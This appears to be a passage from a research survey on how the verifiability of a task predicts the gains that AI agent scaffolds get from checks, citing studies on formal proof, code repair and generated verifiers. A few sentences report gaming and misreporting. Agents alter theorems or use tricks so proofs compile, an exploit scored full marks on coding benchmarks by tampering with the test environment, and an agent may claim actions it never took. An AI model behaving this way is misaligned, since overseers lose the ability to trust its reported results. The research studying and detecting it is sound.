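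Ending runs early could exaggerate the value of recovery if the model writes rough drafts that it expects to revise. The researchers should therefore repeat the test after warning the model that its first complete solution will count. They could also run the same ablation on versions of one model saved during reinforcement learning. If the scaffold's check became less useful as the model's own repair rate rose, that would support the idea that the model had taken over the check's function. They would need to account for first-attempt accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also leaves fewer for the check to catch.

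## Verifiability as a predictor of scaffold gains

If scaffolds help mainly by letting agents catch and repair their mistakes, they should add the most where an agent can check its work cheaply and accurately. Researchers call such tasks verifiable, but the word covers several properties, and a task can have some of them without the others:

- how much a check costs and how long it takes
- how often it accepts wrong work (false passes) or rejects correct work (false alarms)
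- how precisely it shows where the fault lies
- whether the agent can use it during the task
- whether it agrees with the final grader

Checking a maths exam against the answer key is quick, free and accurate, but a student can't do it during the exam, and the key doesn't show which step of a solution went wrong. Substituting a result back into the equation is a worse check in some ways, but the student can do it during the exam.

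The resources needed for each check limit how many ideas an agent can try. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents translated a C compiler and its correctness proof from Rocq to Lean, two proof languages. An agent then tried to improve both versions. With similar token use, 106 of its candidates completed the full build and proof check in Lean, compared with 40 in Rocq. The difference could be because checking takes fewer resources in Lean, or because the agent writes better Lean than Rocq.

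### Wei's law and its gaps

Jason Wei (2025) observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku, for example, can take many trials to fill in but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He argues that training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is and when checks are fast, have little noise, can run on many solutions at once, and can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

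Because the law is about training, it doesn't address whether an agent can use the check while it works. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. That is enough for training, but it doesn't help a scaffold if the agent can't access the key or tests. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition problems that only someone with the answers can grade.

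Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Factoring large numbers doesn't fit this prediction well. The factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how to make a better one, and nobody knows an efficient general method for ordinary computers. A scaffold that ran this check after every guess would gain almost nothing from it.

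### How much a check can add

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the value of a check by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the check passes a share *a* of correct answers and *b* of wrong ones, the gain is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

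This is the most a scaffold can gain by retrying until the check accepts an answer. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Success rate of one attempt | Perfect check | Passes 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | Passes 90% of correct and 50% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 14 |
| 2% | 98 | 14 | 2 |

An imperfect check helps most when an agent's success rate is neither very high nor very low. An agent that nearly always succeeds has little to gain from any check, and one that nearly always fails benefits only if the check very rarely passes a failed attempt.

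Lu and colleagues compared this gain across nine benchmarks and 37 open models, with the models themselves checking answers without tools. The gain was larger for school maths, competition maths, Sudoku and logic formulas than for questions about facts, common sense or science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Across 144 pairings of an answering model with a judging model, the formula was also a good predictor of the actual gain after ten attempts.

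This study is the closest to a direct test of the prediction, and its results support it. However, it covers only single answers to short questions, so it shows only that some answers are easier to judge than others. Models also gained little on any task from judging their own answers. The largest gains came when a model from a different family judged them.

### Formal proof

Lean comes close to an ideal check. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and otherwise returns an error message. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Lean as especially suited to scaffolds because it combines a strict success criterion with structured feedback along the way.

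*OProver* (2026) presents a model and scaffold that revise failed proofs using the compiler's messages and similar proofs from a library. An ablation removed the compiler's feedback from the 8-billion-parameter version. The table shows the share of theorems proved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 87.7% | 91.8% | 33% |
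| ProofNet (university textbooks) | 22.4% | 31.9% | 12% |
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 5.7% | 9.0% | 3% |

The check was equally accurate on all three benchmarks, but the gains ranged from 3.3 to 9.5 points. The model had few failures left to repair on MiniF2F, and it could rarely repair the many failures on PutnamBench. The version without feedback had only one round per attempt, so some of the gains may come from the feedback version using more computation.

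*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the value of a verdict from the value of an error message. It compares two ways of using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. In the first, the model wrote many independent proofs and the compiler picked out any valid one. In the second, the model repeatedly revised one proof using the compiler's errors. Both methods relied on the compiler's exact verdict, but independent proofs hardly helped on the harder problems, while revision produced the largest gain of any part of the scaffold. Memory of earlier attempts produced the second-largest gain, and searching Lean's library the third.

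In the same scaffold, stronger models gained more than weaker ones, the opposite of the pattern with SWE-agent's interface. This may be because even the strong models still failed many PutnamBench problems and were better able to act on the messages.

Even this check can produce false passes. A proof may compile because the agent has altered the theorem or used a programming trick, so Requena and colleagues added fixed rules and a second model to look for cheating. An exact check doesn't guarantee good revisions either. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) found that success depended strongly on the starting proof and on keeping useful partial results. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the compiler reduced very different failed proofs to a small set of recognisable faults, some much easier to repair than others. The paper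 leaves open whether its method would work with noisier checks.

### Choosing answers without an outside check

If gains depend on outside checks, a method that uses none should gain little. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, tested methods that rely on the model's own confidence. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, is low when the model is nearly certain. They generated a set of answers, took the median entropy over the last part of each, and submitted the answer with the lowest median.

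The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model. The first two benchmarks are maths competitions, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Lowest entropy | Any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
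| LiveCodeBench | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |

Over seven datasets, selection by entropy raised the average from 38.8% to 44.1%. Perfect selection would have reached 66.8%, so this measure of confidence captured about a fifth of the possible gain. In a test where a model had to reproduce shapes from engineering drawings as design code, the average overlap with the correct shape rose from 0.41 to 0.45, but the best of 128 attempts reached 0.83. A scaffold can therefore gain something without an outside check, but it would gain far more with an accurate one.

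HealthBench-Hard scores answers to medical questions against an expert list of points to cover. On 100 of its problems, choosing the most confident answer lowered the score by 1.5%, perhaps because a confident answer can still leave out a necessary warning. A second method raised the score by 8.7%. While generating 16 answers in parallel, it periodically dropped some of the less confident ones and copied the more confident ones.

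The paper's abstract highlights a medical gain of 26.5% on complex responses, which came from a third method whose guide model had access to the grading criteria. That is close to oracle feedback, and an agent advising a real patient would not have those criteria. Over all 100 problems, this method gained only 4.8%. The judge in these tests was also a larger model from the same family as the one giving the advice, and Lu and colleagues found that models accept wrong answers from their own family too readily.

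### Eight domains compared

The table compares these results with those from other domains. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent must break into a computer system and find a hidden string, the flag. A dash means none of the studies discussed measured a gain from the check, though others may have.

| Domain | Check available during the task | What it can miss | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
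| Formal proof | Proof compiler | A theorem that the agent has altered | 3.3 to 9.5 points with compiler feedback (*OProver*) |
| Code optimisation | Tests and a timer | Errors on inputs outside the tests | – |
| Software repair | Existing tests and the agent's own | Requirements in the hidden tests | 1.25 points with code execution (Lin and colleagues) |
| Capture-the-flag | A server that accepts or rejects the flag | Why an attack failed | – |
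| Web and desktop tasks | The screen after each action | Wrong values that look normal | About 2 points with backtracking, possibly chance (BEAP-Agent) |
| Open-ended research | Whether code runs and results repeat | Whether the question or conclusion is sound | – |
| Medical advice | None that is reliable without an expert | – | 8.7% with confidence-based resampling (Giannone and colleagues) |
| Factual recall | None from memory alone | – | Smaller than in maths, with another model as judge (Lu and colleagues) |

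Formal proof gains the most points from an outside check, as predicted. But the rows differ in model, starting score and removed component, so they can't establish a ranking. How easily a domain can be checked is also less fixed than the table suggests, since factual recall becomes much easier to check once an agent can search the web. Wei gives the example of BrowseComp, a set of questions that can require searching hundreds of websites to answer, though a proposed answer can often be confirmed quickly with a search.

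### Why software repair doesn't fit

Banning code execution barely changed the scores of strong agents on software repair, even though the task should benefit a lot from it. Tests take little compute, agents can run them at any time, and a failure often points to a line of code. Agentless, an older system that locates a bug and then repairs it without repeated test runs, also scored competitively on SWE-bench.

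The prediction works better if it refers to the particular check and agent rather than to the domain. A check adds much only if first attempts often fail, if the check exposes errors that the grader would count, and if the agent can repair them. With the detection share *d* and repair share *r* from the earlier model, the gain on whole tasks is roughly

(1 − *p*)*dr* − *pf*,

where *p* is now the share of tasks solved without the check and *f* the share of correct solutions that the agent spoils after a false alarm. Suppose that an agent solves 70% of its tasks, its tests expose a fifth of the wrong patches, and it repairs half of those. It gains 3 points before any losses from false alarms. If the tests exposed every wrong patch, it would gain 15.

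ExecCritic's results on SWE-bench Pro support this version. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 11.8 points from the official tests but only 0.7 from its own, although it could run code in both cases. The official tests may also have revealed hidden requirements.

Researchers can explain away almost any result by adding conditions after a prediction fails. To make the refined version a real prediction, they would have to estimate *p*, *d*, *r* and *f* on one set of tasks and use those estimates to predict the result of an ablation on another set.

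Agents may also fail to use a check they have. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Trying to reproduce the bug would have shown that the code needed no change, but the agents proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first made this less common, but they then sometimes failed to patch bugs that were only partly fixed.

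### Generating checks for tasks that have none

Most real tasks come without a ready-made check, so a scaffold might have a model write one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a scaffold for this job. It gives a coding agent the task and its starting environment, but no solution and no official test. The agent then writes a program that will later judge attempts at the task. Veritas adds three things to the agent's usual instructions:

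- a list of the evidence that the program will be able to see, such as a database before and after the attempt
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, which tasks often assume without stating
- nine principles for writing checks, such as testing outcomes rather than a particular method

Under the evidence list, the agent should also trust the state of the environment over an attempt's account of what it did. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, in which case the booking will still be in the database.

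Zhang and colleagues measured how well the generated checks agreed with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as wrong. All the scaffolds used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Best of seven other scaffolds | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.69 | 0.72 |
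| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The last two rows are the better test, because the researchers designed Veritas using tasks from the first two benchmarks. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex CLI wrote better checks than Veritas on all three benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

The generated checks erred mainly by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In a repair loop, false rejections like these could lead an agent to break many correct solutions. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and its check rejects 55% of the correct solutions, it gets 33 false alarms. If it then breaks half of those solutions, it has to repair about 17 of the 40 wrong ones to offset the loss.

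Giving the agent more information made its excessive strictness worse unless it also received the writing principles. On τ²-bench, Veritas without those principles scored 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the plain scaffold it was built on, because the agent wrote more requirements and rejected more correct work.

Official checks tended to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The graders relied on the output of tests that ran in an environment the agent could alter.

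Agreement with an official check doesn't show that a generated check improves performance on the task, and Zhang and colleagues haven't yet used theirs to improve an agent. Most of the attempts they judged were also artificial, such as a reference solution with one file corrupted, and real mistakes may be harder to tell from correct work.

### Weak checks and the limits of strong ones

Two papers from October 2026 examine the effects of a check's quality. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) study systems that revise an agent's instructions and use an automatic check to decide whether to adopt the revision. They measure a check's strength by its correlation with a trusted reference, so a check that approves everything scores 0. On 80 runs of airline customer-service tasks, a language-model judge scored 0.70. It passed 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the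 successful ones. The estimate is imprecise because all twelve errors came from three tasks.

To test how much the strength of a check matters, Wang and Qi flipped a chosen share of the reference verdicts at random and used the weakened check to pick one of eight revised prompts. At a strength of 0.6, the chosen prompt did almost as well as the one picked by a perfect check. At 0, its success rate was 6.7 points lower. This fits the prediction, but the trend wasn't statistically significant with only 20 test tasks. The best prompt also beat the average by only 6.9 points, so even a perfect check could add little.

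A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. Uniphore, the company where Wang and Qi work, used a language model to score the variety of its training data. In the setting the company had deployed, the model gave the same score in all 40 test runs, even when a few examples dominated the data. An easy way to find such failures is to remove the property a check is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes.

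Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes finding a solution faster from being able to find it at all. The experiment uses small logic programs and no language model. Each program has seven gates, each AND, OR or XOR, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. A perfect check compares a program with its target and, if the program is wrong, returns an input on which the two disagree. One search tries the programs in order and ignores these examples, while the other skips every program that contradicts an example it has already seen.

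The first search needed 1,094 checks on average and the second about 10. Both solved every target given enough checks, so the feedback improved the success rate only when checks were limited. With 35 checks, the second search always succeeded and the first solved 1.6% of the targets. When the search was allowed to change only four of the seven gates, it could reach just 81 targets, however good the feedback was. Better checking likewise won't help a scaffold that lacks a necessary tool or permission.

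### Training as a confounder

Models also receive more training in verifiable domains, because a check that is easy to run can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that as data and computation grow, a simple method using checked attempts increasingly outperforms methods that only imitate expert solutions. A difference in scaffold gains between mathematics and medicine may therefore come from the models' training as well as from the checks.

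A small scaffold gain in a highly verifiable domain may reflect the model's reasoning training. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from judging their own answers again. In the two Qwen families, reasoning training improved the models' answers but reduced their gains from self-checking.

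Training can also make the gain look larger. *OProver*'s model was trained to revise proofs using compiler messages in the same format that it received during the test. Its ablation therefore measures how much those messages help a model trained to use them, and a model without that training might gain less. Requena and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Claude, so their result depends less on such training, though Claude may have seen plenty of Lean in its training data too.

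Comparisons within one domain avoid much of this problem. ExecCritic, for example, compared official tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests while keeping the model and its training the same. Wang and Qi's method of flipping verdicts could allow a similar comparison in formal proof, where a researcher can start with an almost perfect check and make it worse by a known amount.
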